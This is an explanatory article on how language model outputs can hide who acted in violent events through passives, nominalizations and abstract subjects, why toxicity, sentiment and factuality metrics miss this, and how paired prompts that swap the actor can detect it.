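# Detecting Framing Bias in Language Model Outputs That Toxicity, Sentiment and Factuality Metrics Miss

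## Framing bias and how grammar assigns action and blame

Framing means selecting and stressing some aspects of an event in a way that favours a particular reading of its cause, blame or remedy. Every account involves some framing because none can include everything. Framing bias is framing that differs between comparable actors, or departs from a source, without a factual reason. Critics have long accused newspapers and police press offices of it. The same concern now applies to language models because people use them to summarize news and to ask who did what in a conflict. A model's answer can be polite, neutral in tone and correct in every statement, and still describe one side's killings as actions and the other side's as things that happened.

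The definition of framing goes back to Robert Entman's article *Framing*, published in the *Journal of Communication* in 1993. Entman writes that to frame is to select part of a perceived reality and make it more salient in a text, and so promote a definition of the problem, an account of its causes, a moral evaluation or a treatment. A writer can treat a shooting at a demonstration as a failure of crowd control or as an abuse of force. Each choice suggests a different culprit and remedy, and neither requires a false statement or a rude word.

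Computational linguists have used "framing bias" in a narrower sense. Recasens, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky (2013), in *Linguistic Models for Analyzing and Detecting Biased Language*, collected edits that Wikipedia's volunteers had made to remove bias, and sorted a sample of 100. They classed 57% as framing bias, meaning subjective or one-sided words, such as "liberated" where an editor preferred "captured", or "McMansions" where an editor preferred "homes". They classed the other 43% as epistemological bias, where the wording makes a proposition more or less believable. For example, "claimed" casts doubt on what somebody said, unlike "stated", while "realized" presupposes that what follows is true.

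Words that cast doubt may affect readers less than expected. *Modeling Subjective Assessments of Guilt in Newspaper Crime Narratives* (Kreiss, Wang and Potts, 2020) cites an earlier experiment in which hedges such as "allegedly" changed what readers thought the author believed about a suspect, but not how guilty they themselves thought the suspect was. Still, a summary in which police "state" and protesters "claim" treats the two groups unequally, which is framing bias in the wider sense.

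Both of the Wikipedia classes involve specific words that an editor can identify, and Recasens and colleagues kept only edits of five words or fewer. "Three protesters were shot dead" contains no slanted term but omits who shot them, so detecting the missing actor requires examining the grammar.

### Agents, patients and the ways to lose an actor

The unit of analysis is the clause, which consists of a verb and its subject, objects and modifiers. "Police fired after the crowd refused to leave" is one sentence but two clauses, built on "fired" and "refused". Each participant in a clause has a semantic role, the part it plays in the event whatever its grammatical position. The agent does the action and the patient undergoes it. The man is the patient in both "Police shot a man" and "A man was shot by police", although he is the object of the first and the subject of the second. Counting grammatical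 subjects therefore does not show who acts in a text. Identifying the agents requires labeling the roles, by hand or with software.

Each clause has to be labelled separately because a writer can name the agent of one act and omit the agent of the next. *Officer-Involved* (Moreno-Medina, Ouss and colleagues, 2025), a study of American news about police killings, gives an example from a broadcast in which officials say that a man "was shot after he refused to drop a knife". The man is the only agent in the quoted words, which omit who shot him.

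English has several ways to leave out who acted, and the best known is the agentless passive. In a passive clause, a writer can drop "by police" and still have a complete sentence, though the reader still knows that somebody fired. Even a phrase with "by" doesn't always name the agent. In 2021, after an officer's bullet went through a wall and killed a girl, the Los Angeles police tweeted that she "was struck by gunfire".

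Nominalization turns an action into a noun ("the shooting", "the crackdown"), so a sentence can mention the action without naming who did it. The stock American phrase "officer-involved shooting", as Moreno-Medina and colleagues point out, puts an officer at the scene without specifying whether the officer fired or whether anyone died.

Intransitive verbs take no object, and some, such as "die", have no place for an agent. Other verbs can be transitive or intransitive, as in "she broke the toy" and "the toy broke". The warning sign is a subject that undergoes a change rather than acts, not the intransitive verb itself, since the subjects of "police fired" and "protesters marched" are agents.

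The last route uses something that has no will of its own as the subject, as in "tensions escalated" or "violence claimed three lives". Nominalization often supplies the noun, as in another of the broadcasts, which attributes the death to a "shooting": "An officer-involved shooting late Thursday night claimed the life of a Monroe man."

Agent deletion occurs when a text uses any of these ways to omit an actor whom the source or the known facts identify. If neither identifies the actor, the omission is not agent deletion.

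### One event in five sentences

In a fictional case, officers and demonstrators scuffle for an hour outside a ministry. Police then open fire and kill three protesters, and nobody disputes who fired. All five of these sentences are true.

| | Sentence | Grammar | What a reader can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Police shot three protesters dead. | Active | Who fired, what they did, who died |
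| 2 | Three protesters were shot dead by police. | Passive with agent | The same facts, with the dead placed first |
| 3 | Three protesters were shot dead. | Agentless passive | That somebody shot them, but not who |
| 4 | A shooting left three protesters dead. | Nominalization | That there was gunfire and protesters died; not who fired, or at whom |
| 5 | Three people died as clashes escalated. | Intransitive verb, abstract cause | That three people died during some kind of fighting |

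The first two sentences give the same information. From the third onward, the police are not mentioned, so a reader who knows nothing else might think the shooter was a sniper, a member of a rival group or another demonstrator. The fourth also omits the link between the shooter and the victims, so the victims could have been bystanders to an exchange of fire.

The fifth sentence omits the most. Its three people could have died in a crush or a fire, and they could have been officers. Replacing "protesters" with "people" changes a noun, not the verb, but it removes the sign that the dead were there to make a demand. That affects their political subjecthood, their standing in the text as actors who decide, claim or resist. The sentence also adds an implication, since "clashes" suggests two sides fighting, and "as" leaves the reader to decide whether the clashes caused the deaths or only coincided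 with them. The sentence would still pass a fact-check, because there were scuffles and three people did die.

A neighbouring sentence can name an actor that another sentence leaves out. If a summary opens with the fifth sentence and the next one reads "Police had fired into the crowd", the reader learns who acted one sentence later. American television news often names the actor and describes the act in separate sentences. Moreno-Medina and colleagues studied 58,033 stories about civilian homicides that all named the suspect, but only 1,735 of the sentences describing the killings contained the name.

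### Experiments on wording and blame

The best evidence that grammar affects judgment concerns intransitive verbs. Fausey and Boroditsky (2010), in *How much for a transitive?*, gave 236 Stanford students a short story about a restaurant fire. One group read that Mrs. Smith "toppled the candle" and "ignited the whole tablecloth too". The other group read that "the candle toppled" and "the whole tablecloth ignited too". Both versions used the same nouns, verbs and adjectives. On a blame scale from 1 to 7, the first group averaged 4.83 and the second 4.01, a difference of about half a standard deviation (d = 0.53). The first group also wanted Mrs. Smith to pay $935 of the $1,500 damage, 36% more than the $689 the second group chose.

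Two further studies ruled out simpler explanations. To test whether the wording changed the fine only by changing the blame, the experimenters told 179 other students how much blame an independent panel had put on Mrs. Smith. The transitive wording still raised the payment by 26%. The third study tested whether readers relied on the wording only because they had no other information. It used a famous event, the 2004 Super Bowl performance in which Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast, and many of the 589 participants watched the clip. Participants who read that Timberlake "tore part of the bodice" gave him 38.8% of the blame, compared with 30.5% from those who read that "part of the bodice tore". Seeing the video, before or after reading, did not remove the difference.

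The effect of wording on blame has replicated well in English but poorly in Croatian. *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame* (Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić, 2022) reran the two restaurant studies. The original results held with a large sample of American English speakers. With Croatian students, the first study found a smaller effect on blame and none on the fine, and the second found no effect. *The role of linguistic agentivity in the attribution of blame* (Posavec) then tested a range of accident stories in Croatian. The wording affected blame in some stories but did not affect the penalty in any of them. The English effect sizes may therefore not carry over to audits in other languages. The English evidence also lacks variety. *'he Ignited the Napkin' Versus 'the Napkin Ignited'* (Sudo, Durant and colleagues, 2019) found the effect again,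 with no sign that it depended on the race of the person in the story, but it also used the napkin fire.

These experiments did not test the passive, as Fausey and Boroditsky note, and the results for the passive are weaker. Henley, Miller and Beazley (1995), in *Syntax, Semantics, and Sexual Violence*, had 54 college students read mock news reports of rape, battery, robbery and murder. When the reports of violence against women were in the passive, men, but not women, attributed less harm to the victim and less responsibility to the perpetrator. Both men and women were more accepting of such violence. The pattern found only in men deserves caution because splitting 54 readers by sex and wording leaves small groups. Meluzzi and colleagues (2021) gave 274 Italian readers differently worded versions of a report on gender-based violence, and found that readers could assign less responsibility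 to the perpetrator when the wording was passive or nominal.

The largest test, by Moreno-Medina and colleagues, separates the effect of the passive voice from the effect of omitting the agent. They showed 2,402 American adults a news story based on a real police killing, in one of four wordings. In the headline, an officer "killed a 52-year-old man", or a man "was killed by a police officer", "was killed in an officer-involved shooting" or "died in an officer-involved shooting". These correspond roughly to sentences 1, 2, 4 and 5 above, except that every version mentioned an officer. The researchers kept that mention because readers of "a person died" could not have guessed that police were present.

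Switching from the active to the plain passive did not significantly change any of the three judgments of the officer, but removing the explicit agent did. The share of readers who held the officer morally responsible fell by 9 percentage points, or 13% of the active-voice figure, and support for departmental and legal penalties fell by 7% and 8%, respectively.

The experiment also varied whether the story mentioned that the dead man "was reportedly armed". Including that clause lowered judgments of the officer's responsibility by 9 points, about as much as removing the officer from the grammar did. The reported weapon had a much larger effect than the grammar on support for penalties, reducing it by 19% and 22%. The grammar's effect was also weaker on questions less directly about the incident, and intended donations to a police reform group fell by only about 4%. In a review of the psychology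 of framing, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) remark on how readily people are drawn to fantastical stories about the manipulative powers of language, and the size of these effects is a useful corrective to such stories.

Participants also retold the story in their own words a few minutes later. Of those who had read the active version, 92% wrote explicitly that police had shot or killed the man. The share was almost the same for the passive and "was killed in" versions, so those readers had understood what happened, and missing information does not explain any softening of their judgment. Readers of the "died" version were 16 percentage points less likely to report that police did it, so for some of them that wording had obscured who killed the man. People also tended to copy the grammar they had read, so the framing of a slanted summary can spread to people who never read it.

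Counting passives is therefore a poor way for an audit to measure harm. The sentences to look for are those in which the reader cannot tell who acted. A combined score can hide this distinction, as the same researchers' news data show. In 466,636 television sentences about killings, 36% of those about police killings had at least one obscuring structure, compared with 29% for civilian gun homicides. With controls, the rate of passives was 5.1 points higher in police stories, and the rate of sentences with no explicit agent was 3.4 points higher. The categories overlap, but the larger gap was in passives, which affected readers less.

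Researchers have studied abstract and inanimate agents less, and the results are mixed. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) had 122 students read about a medical chatbot whose bad advice put people in hospital. In one version the chatbot "made an error when it recommended" a dangerous cure, and in the other the recommendation "was generated by" it. Average responsibility ratings for the chatbot were 50 and 49 out of 100. Only readers with little experience of AI blamed the chatbot more when it was the grammatical agent. This experiment cannot settle whether "tensions escalated" draws blame away from police in a similar way.

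Outside the laboratory, it is harder to establish whether wording influences blame or the reverse. In *Assessing Cognitive Linguistic Influences in the Assignment of Blame*, Zhou, Smith and Lee examined more than 22,000 accounts of disputes on a forum where users vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. How often writers used the passive about themselves, and how often they appeared as agent or patient, differed with the verdict. But writers who are in the wrong may write differently. In an experiment from *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?*, people watched an event and then described it. Those who thought the outcome was intentional were more likely to choose transitive verbs, which suggests that wording can follow a judgment as well as cause one. A slant in a language model's output may therefore have come from the text it was given or from what it learned in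 training.

### When leaving the actor out is right

Passives are often good English and good reporting. If nobody knows who fired, "a man was shot last night" is accurate, and "an unknown person shot a man" adds nothing. A headline about the victims has reason to put them first. Nominalization saves space once a story has described the event in full. Hilton (2013) notes that the intransitive "the toy broke" is natural because toys break in many ways and the cause may not matter. Hilton argues that verbs of sexual violence are different because they entail a sentient agent who acts by choice. "Shoot" is usually closer to those verbs than to "break".

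News stories also tend to use the passive for violence regardless of who commits it. Henley and colleagues classified 1,501 verbs in news stories and found the passive more often with both rape and murder than with comparison verbs, possibly because the verbs are negative. A high rate of passives in coverage of one group is therefore weak evidence of bias unless it is compared with the rate for another group. Moreno-Medina and colleagues compared police killings only with homicides in which the story named a suspect, so reporters in both cases had someone to use as the subject of the sentence.

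Rewriting a sentence to name an agent can introduce factual errors. Minnema, Lai and colleagues (2023), in *Responsibility Perspective Transfer for Italian Femicide News*, had GPT-3, an early large language model, rewrite Italian news sentences to place more responsibility on the perpetrator. One source sentence was a quotation asking how people should feel "when there have been two deaths". GPT-3 added a man who had killed his ex-wife and then his new partner. In the real case, the man had killed his ex-partner and then himself.

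## What toxicity, sentiment and factuality scores catch and miss

A factuality check would probably have caught the killing that GPT-3 invented, because these checks flag statements that the source does not support. They are much worse at catching a true sentence that leaves out the killer. Toxicity and sentiment scores, which researchers have long used to look for bias in generated text, also do poorly at this. These metrics detect real problems, but each one's definition determines what it misses.

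### Toxicity

For most of the past decade, the standard tool for measuring toxicity has been Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. It scores a short text between 0 and 1. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion. Separate scores cover insults, profanity, threats and attacks on identity.

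The toxicity score comes from a model that Jigsaw trained on human ratings. According to *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023), between 3 and 10 crowd workers rated each comment, and the share who called it toxic became its label. Researchers therefore tend to treat the score as an estimate of the share of readers who would find a text toxic. In *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025), for instance, a score of 0.7 means that 7 out of 10 people would find the text toxic.

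*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) rejects that reading because Jigsaw normalized the scores on data in which half the comments were toxic, and real comment sections contain far fewer toxic comments. If one comment in twenty is toxic, a probability of 0.7 on evenly split data becomes about 0.11 under Bayes' rule. The scores can still rank texts, but an audit should not report them as percentages of readers.

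Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, built the best-known test of language models on this score. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, and cut each sentence in half. The first half became a prompt. Each model continued every prompt 25 times, and Perspective scored the continuations. The main measure, expected maximum toxicity, takes the worst score for each prompt and averages over the prompts. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a later multilingual version, gives it as a formula, which with a subscript added for the separate continuations is:

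$$\mathrm{EMT} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\max_{i}\, t\big(f(p)_i\big)$$

Here *P* is the set of prompts, *f(p)ᵢ* is the model's *i*-th continuation of prompt *p*, and *t* is the toxicity score. A second measure is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scored 0.5 or more. When GPT-3 continued non-toxic prompts, its expected maximum toxicity was 0.52, and half the prompts produced at least one toxic continuation. These figures are from before OpenAI trained the model to behave as an assistant. The maximum is useful for finding a single vile answer, but it is a poor way to find framing bias, which usually consists of small differences that recur across many answers.

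Toxicity scores detect bias in the form of open hostility. If a model insults one religious group more often than another, the average scores will differ. But the scores have biases of their own. Hartmann and colleagues recount that in Jigsaw's early tests, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic because it named an identity. An abusive word in Hindi scored 0.10, while its English equivalent scored 0.97. Jigsaw's service receives no information about a text's speaker, target or conversation, and it scored only the first 501 characters. When other researchers compared its scores with human coding of incivility in tweets by members of Congress, the best F1 at any threshold was 0.33, where 1 is perfect.

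Jigsaw also retrained the model, sometimes without announcing it. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) reports that when the RealToxicityPrompts prompts were scored again with a later version, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. The new scores also changed the order of the 37 models in the toxicity ranking of HELM, a widely used suite of benchmarks.

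Nobody will be able to repeat that exercise after December 31, 2026, which Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as Perspective's last day of service. Jigsaw offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues surveyed 241 papers to see how much research this affects. Researchers used Perspective to evaluate language models in 61 of the papers, to filter training data in 29, to study online discussion in 50, and as a baseline for other classifiers in 83. The other 18 papers were critiques. When a developer used Perspective both to filter the training data and to evaluate the resulting model, the evaluation could not reveal Perspective's own mistakes.

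No single tool has replaced Perspective. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data Jigsaw released for public competitions. OpenAI's moderation endpoint scores thirteen fixed categories, and OpenAI can change the model behind it. On a sample of tweets, *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) found correlations with Perspective of 0.85 for Detoxify and 0.72 for OpenAI's tool, so both measure much the same thing as Perspective. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are language models that classify text against a policy the user writes. An auditor could write a policy about missing actors, but there is no evidence yet that a model judge would label this new task correctly. For new evaluations, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or open classifiers whose version the researcher can keep fixed.

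### Sentiment and regard

A sentiment score measures how positive or negative a text is overall. VADER, an analyzer from 2014, uses a dictionary of words with positive or negative values. It combines the values of the words in a text, adjusts for context such as negation, and returns a number from −1 to 1.

Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *BOLD*, used VADER to compare how language models wrote about 43 groups. Their 23,679 prompts are openings of Wikipedia sentences, such as "Anthony Tyler Quinn is an American actor who", and models of the time, including GPT-2, completed them. Before scoring, the researchers replaced personal names with "Person", and the names of religions, ideologies and professions with "XYZ", so that the scorer would not react to the name itself. They counted a text as negative if it scored −0.5 or lower and as positive if it scored 0.5 or higher. The gap between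 two groups is then a subtraction:

$$\text{gap}(A,B) = \frac{\text{negative texts about } A}{\text{all texts about } A} - \frac{\text{negative texts about } B}{\text{all texts about } B}$$

Texts about male actors were negative in 6.9% of cases, and texts about female actors in 4.7%. The share was 8.2% for African Americans and 4.9% for Asian Americans. The method needs enough text for such comparisons. Hinduism had the lowest negative share of any religion, 1.38%, but with only 12 prompts and six sources of text, that is about one negative text in 72. Toxicity scores were less informative because fewer than 0.5% of the texts were toxic.

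The prompts for different groups also come from articles about different people, so a gap may partly reflect the prompts. Dhamala and colleagues tried to limit this by using only actors to compare men and women, and by scoring the original Wikipedia sentences as a baseline. The more serious limit for framing is that 77% of the texts in that comparison counted as neutral, and two neutral texts contribute equally to the gap however differently they describe who did what.

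Two years earlier, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, showed that sentiment scores can also misrepresent how a text portrays people. They ran two popular analyzers on "XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years", and both rated it neutral. Conversely, "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone" has negative sentiment but makes the reader think well of XYZ. They proposed measuring regard instead, meaning whether a sentence would make most people think better or worse of the group it mentions.

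To test the idea, they gave models openings such as "The woman worked as" and "The man was known for", and had three people label each of 360 continuations for sentiment and regard. Dropping unclear cases left 302. The human sentiment and regard labels agreed closely for sentences about reputation, with a rank correlation of 0.95, but less well for sentences about occupations, at 0.70. VADER's sentiment scores correlated less well with the regard labels, at 0.69 for reputation and 0.54 for occupations. People describe jobs in neutral words, and the prejudice is in which job the model assigns.

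The researchers then trained a regard classifier on 212 of the labeled sentences, and it was right on a little under 80% of a 30-sentence test set. On GPT-2's output, it usually showed wider gaps in negative scores between groups than VADER did. In BOLD, the direction of the gender gap depended on the metric. Sentiment was less favorable toward men across all sources, but the regard classifier found negative regard in 33.0% of GPT-2's texts about women and 27.9% of its texts about men.

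Regard is closer to framing than sentiment is because it measures the attitude a text shows toward a particular group. But its classifier was trained on sentences about gender, race and sexual orientation, so Dhamala and colleagues used it only for gender and two racial groups. Nobody has shown that it works for other kinds of groups, such as police and protesters or two opposing armies.

Both benchmarks date from the era of GPT-2. The 2025 survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* still includes BOLD but notes that it covers only English and may carry over Wikipedia's biases. Developers now report other tests. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic used an automated evaluation to test whether six models treat opposing political views with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. In a June 2026 evaluation report, Anthropic listed three kinds of bias and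 integrity test: political even-handedness, a question-answering benchmark for social stereotypes, and election integrity. Even-handedness suits political text better than sentiment does, but two answers can match in depth and quality even when only one states who fired.

### Factuality

The most influential factuality score for long answers is FActScore. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, defined it in two steps. The first splits the text into atomic facts, short sentences that each carry one piece of information. The second checks each of them against a trusted source, which in their study was Wikipedia. The score for an answer *y* is the share of its atomic facts *A* that the source *C* supports:

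$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y}\mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

A model's score is the average of *f* over the prompts it answers. Human annotators checked biographies of 183 people this way and gave the ChatGPT of the time a score of 58.3%. Because checking by hand cost about $4 per biography, the researchers also automated both steps. Others have since changed the claim extractor, the search or the judge, but often kept the formula. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, computes the same ratio.

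This ratio is a precision score, which measures how much of what the text says is right. Min and colleagues warn that a model can raise its score by stating fewer facts. Agent deletion usually leaves the score unchanged, because it replaces a claim such as "police shot three protesters" with "three protesters were shot", which is also true. If a text makes *n* claims and the source supports *s* of them, both numbers stay the same. Removing a supported claim altogether would change the score from *s*/*n* to (*s* − 1)/(*n* − 1), which is the same if every claim was supported and slightly lower if some were not.

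Leaving out the agent can even raise a factuality score. If the source does not settle who fired, an active sentence that names the shooter counts as an unsupported claim, while an agentless sentence counts as a supported one. FActScore assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, and that the source does not contradict itself. These assumptions are reasonable for biographies, but in reports of a conflict, where each side blames the other, they often fail just where the text assigns responsibility.

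The splitting step will not restore the actor either. For this step, *FactReasoner* (2025) prompts the model to include nothing "beyond what is explicitly stated" in the paragraph. The rule is sensible because it helps keep the splitter from attributing invented claims to the text, but it also leaves the actor out of any claim drawn from an agentless clause.

Checking claims one by one can also miss misleading texts made only of true statements, as Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) showed in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*. In their example, Mike is violent towards Amy, who leaves him and later goes out with John. If the text mentions the outing first, the outing seems to have provoked the violence. They made four such reordered versions of each of 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes, and tested whether evaluators scored the faithful summaries higher.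 On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, FActScore reached 50.45, and the best evaluator, a language model that read the whole text at once, reached 64.23. Adding a check on the order of events improved on the existing claim-by-claim methods by over 8%, but this check does not test for a missing actor.

Recall is the more promising correction. It counts how many of the facts a good answer should contain are in the answer. *LongRecall* (2025) defines it as the share of reference facts that follow from the facts in the output. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) explains that an older shortcut, from the LongFact benchmark, divides the number of supported claims by a target number. This does not help here, because a claim that leaves out who acted counts towards the target as much as any other.

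Jafari and colleagues instead retrieve documents, extract reference facts from them, and weight each fact by its importance. A language model rates every fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience to the topic. The method rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and combines them into a weight *w*:

$$\text{weighted recall} = \frac{\sum_{k} w_k\,\mathbb{1}[\text{fact } k \text{ is covered}]}{\sum_{k} w_k}$$

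How much the score drops when an output leaves out the actor depends heavily on the weights. Suppose there are ten reference facts, one of which is that police fired. If all ten count equally, omitting that fact lowers the score by 10 percentage points, the same as omitting the name of the street. If the judge rates that fact 5 for both relevance and salience, rates the other nine 2 for both, and the two ratings count equally, the weights are 1 and 0.25, and the same omission lowers the score by 31 points.

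The gap between recall and precision depends on the material. On one set of questions, GPT-4o-mini had a precision of 33.4% and a recall of 7.2%, but on the LongFact questions its recall was higher, at 42.6% against 38.6%. Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026) write in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* that most work on long answers still measures precision. Their benchmark, GAMUT, scores completeness on 1,813 everyday questions about photographs, and the best of 14 models reached 58.7%.

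GAMUT's scoring rule also penalizes omission, but less than contradiction. A judge compares an answer with a list of checks. Within each level of importance, an answer earns 1 for each check it meets, 0.5 for each it partly meets and 0 for each it misses, and loses 2 for each it contradicts. The total is divided by the number of checks, with each contradicted check counted twice. With four checks at the same level, an answer that meets three and omits who fired scores 3/4, or 0.75. An answer that meets three and names the wrong shooter scores (3 − 2)/(3 + 2), or 0.2. The rule is meant to put a cautious answer above a confidently wrong one, which is right for most questions, but it also means that a model loses fairly little by omitting the actor when naming them is risky.

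### The police example under each metric

The five sentences about the fictional shooting illustrate these definitions. The table shows the information available to each metric, assuming the source clearly states that police shot the three protesters.

| Metric | Sentences 1 and 2 (police named) | Sentences 3 and 4 (shooting, no shooter) | Sentence 5 ("died as clashes escalated") |
|---|---|---|---|
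| Toxicity | No insult, slur or threat | No insult, slur or threat | No insult, slur or threat |
| Sentiment | Negative event: "shot", "dead" | Negative event: "shot" or "shooting", "dead" | Negative event: "died", "clashes" |
| Regard for the police | Negative, or split between readers | No police to rate | No police to rate |
| Precision | All claims supported | All claims supported | All claims supported |
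| Recall of "police shot three protesters" | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

None of the five sentences is rude, so all of them should score low by Perspective's definition of toxicity. Gehman and colleagues note that such classifiers rely too heavily on individual words. If the violent vocabulary does raise the scores a little, it will raise them most for the sentences with "shot" and "dead", and the fifth sentence, which hides the most, will appear the least toxic.

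VADER adds up almost the same words in the first three sentences. The second differs from the first only by "were" and "by", and the third drops "by police", which changes the total only if the dictionary gives "police" a value. The fourth and fifth may score differently because "shooting", "died" and "clashes" have values of their own, but that difference comes from the choice of words for a sad event. A sentence with both "police" and "died" could get the same score as one with only "died". Sentiment does register some framing that depends on the verb, as in the labeling guidelines of Sheng and colleagues, which count "Finland won against Russia" as positive and "Russia lost to Finland" as negative. The slant in the police example comes from leaving out a noun.

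Regard is a partial exception, because it does separate the first two sentences from the rest. Readers of "police shot three protesters dead" may well think worse of the police, or disagree about them, and the guidelines have a category for sentences that divide people. The other three sentences give readers nobody to think worse of. An auditor has to either drop those texts or mark them as neutral towards the police, and both choices make the model's treatment of the police look milder without recording why. A gap in regard between police and protesters could also arise because one side did more of the killing. The guidelines class "XYZ was murdered by a neighbor" as having no impact on regard for XYZ, because the murder is external to XYZ. Regard for the protesters may therefore be the same whether or not the text names their killers.

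All five sentences get full marks for precision, even the fifth, because a summary can omit the actor without contradicting anything. Recall is the only metric in the table that penalizes the omission, and it does so only under two conditions. First, the reference fact must name the police. If the evaluator extracts its reference facts from news reports with the wording "three protesters were shot", the third sentence covers them completely. Second, the judge must require the sentence to name the actor. A lenient judge might give half credit to a sentence that gets the shooting and the victims right. Even when both conditions hold, an average over all facts does not show which facts are missing. A model could omit the shooter when police kill and omit the time of day when protesters kill, and get the same score on both. The auditor would see the difference only by counting facts about actors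 separately.

Toxicity, sentiment and factual precision metrics each reduce a text to a single property (its hostility, its overall tone, or the truth of what it does say), and that property changes little when the text leaves out who acted. Suppose a model writes "protesters shot three officers dead" when protesters kill, and "three protesters were shot dead" when police do. If a metric gives both sentences the same score, the average gap between the groups is zero however many outputs are sampled. A larger sample only makes the zero look more certain, and better calibration does not help, because the difference was lost when the metric scored each sentence. Similarly, two groups can have equal sentiment scores even when the text describes one as acting and the other only as having things happen to it. A clean result on these three metrics is therefore no evidence that a model attributes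 actions evenly across groups.

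## Testing with paired prompts that swap the actor

Paired prompts test whether a model treats comparable actors alike. An auditor gives the same model two prompts that describe the same event and set the same task in the same words, changing only the actor named, and compares the answers. A difference that keeps recurring must come from how the model responds to the name.

### Building the pairs

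Two actors make a good pair when they could plausibly play the same part in the same event. Two armies or two neighboring states usually qualify. Police and protesters are harder to pair because police have legal powers to use force that protesters lack, so a difference in how a model describes the same gunshot may be justified. An auditor studying police can pair the police forces of two countries, or keep the police the same and change who is protesting.

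Both prompts in a pair should state who acted, with the same grammar, because a model may copy a sentence structure that leaves the actor out.

*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of prompts designed to differ only in which country is the aggressor and which is the target. Its 61 templates, written with help from postdoctoral researchers in international law, each describe one country's unlawful act against another, such as a war crime or a violation of maritime law. Towns have generic names such as "Eastville", and armies are always called "the armed forces of" a named country. Every scenario is set in the same future year so that it cannot coincide with an event in the model's training data. The model gets one of four tasks: classify the act under the law, rate its severity, defend the aggressor or defend the target.

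Swapping the two countries in a prompt changes both the attacker and the victim. If a model condemns a Russian attack on Ukraine more firmly than a Ukrainian attack on Russia, the cause could be how it treats Russia as an attacker or how it treats Ukraine as a victim. To separate these causes, an auditor can keep the victim the same, perhaps an invented country, and change only the attacker.

### Separating the swap from ordinary variation

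Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so answers to the same prompt vary, and an auditor should run each prompt several times. Suppose the model names the shooters in 18 of 20 answers when they are protesters and in 12 of 20 when they are police. The gap is 30 percentage points, but with so few answers the 95% margin of error is about 25 points either way. More runs would narrow the margin, but only for that one event. A conclusion about events in general needs many events, each treated as one observation however many answers it produced. Abboud and colleagues follow this logic in their confidence intervals by resampling whole templates, since pairs built from the same template are not independent.

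When the outcome is the wording of a whole answer and not a yes or no, Haque, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *GPF-LIVENEWS*, offer a way to subtract the randomness. They turn each answer into a vector *z* of length 1 and measure how far apart two answers are. For *n* prompts that differ only in the identity named, the average distance is

$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left(1 - z_i^{\top} z_j\right)$$

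They then run the same prompt repeatedly, take the average distance *N* between answers for the same identity, and score the effect of the identity as

$$S = \max\{0,\; D - N\}$$

The subtraction is sound, but setting negative values to zero biases averages upward. If the identity made no difference, *D* − *N* would still vary around zero by chance, and zeroing the negative values would make the average positive. An auditor who averages over many events should keep the negative values.

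Haque and colleagues vary the reader's identity rather than the actor in the event. Each prompt opens by giving the reader one of 42 identities, from "Catholic" to "Coastal Elite", then asks a question about a recent BBC or Reuters headline, such as how the news affects "me". With seven kinds of question, each article produces 294 prompts. Across 23 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, answers differed most when the prompt asked which actions or policies would affect the reader's life (average distance 0.072). Of the six identity groups, gender and sexuality produced the largest differences (0.070) and politics the smallest (0.039).

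These distances are hard to interpret as bias because the prompts invite the model to tailor its answer, and a report on jobs does affect a student and a pensioner differently. Haque and colleagues therefore treat a high score as a reason for a person to read the answers. The distances also capture grammar poorly because they are calculated from TF-IDF vectors, which count words and give rarer ones more weight. Two answers that mention different identities will differ even if the rest of the text is identical, while dropping "by police" from a long answer will barely change the score.

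#### Control pairs

Abboud and colleagues instead turned randomness off for nearly all prompts, took one answer to each, and used control pairs to find out how inconsistent a model is anyway. Of their 32 country pairs, 16 are the main pairs: eight in active or recent conflict, such as Russia and Ukraine, and eight in political tension, such as China and the United States. The controls are eight pairs without a salient recent conflict, such as France and Germany, and eight pairs of fictional countries, such as Estrygon and Barataria. A model has learned nothing about the fictional countries, so if it treats them differently, the cause is its general unreliability.

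A model judge, Claude Opus 4.5, reads both answers of a pair and gives 0 to 3 points for inconsistency on each of five dimensions:

- framing, meaning loaded or neutral language
- severity, meaning how serious the harm appears
- argumentation, meaning the depth of reasoning
- normative reasoning, meaning which legal standards the answer applies
- attribution, meaning whom the answer holds responsible

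The judge scores every pair twice, once with the answers in each order. The pair's score, out of 15, is the mean of the two totals.

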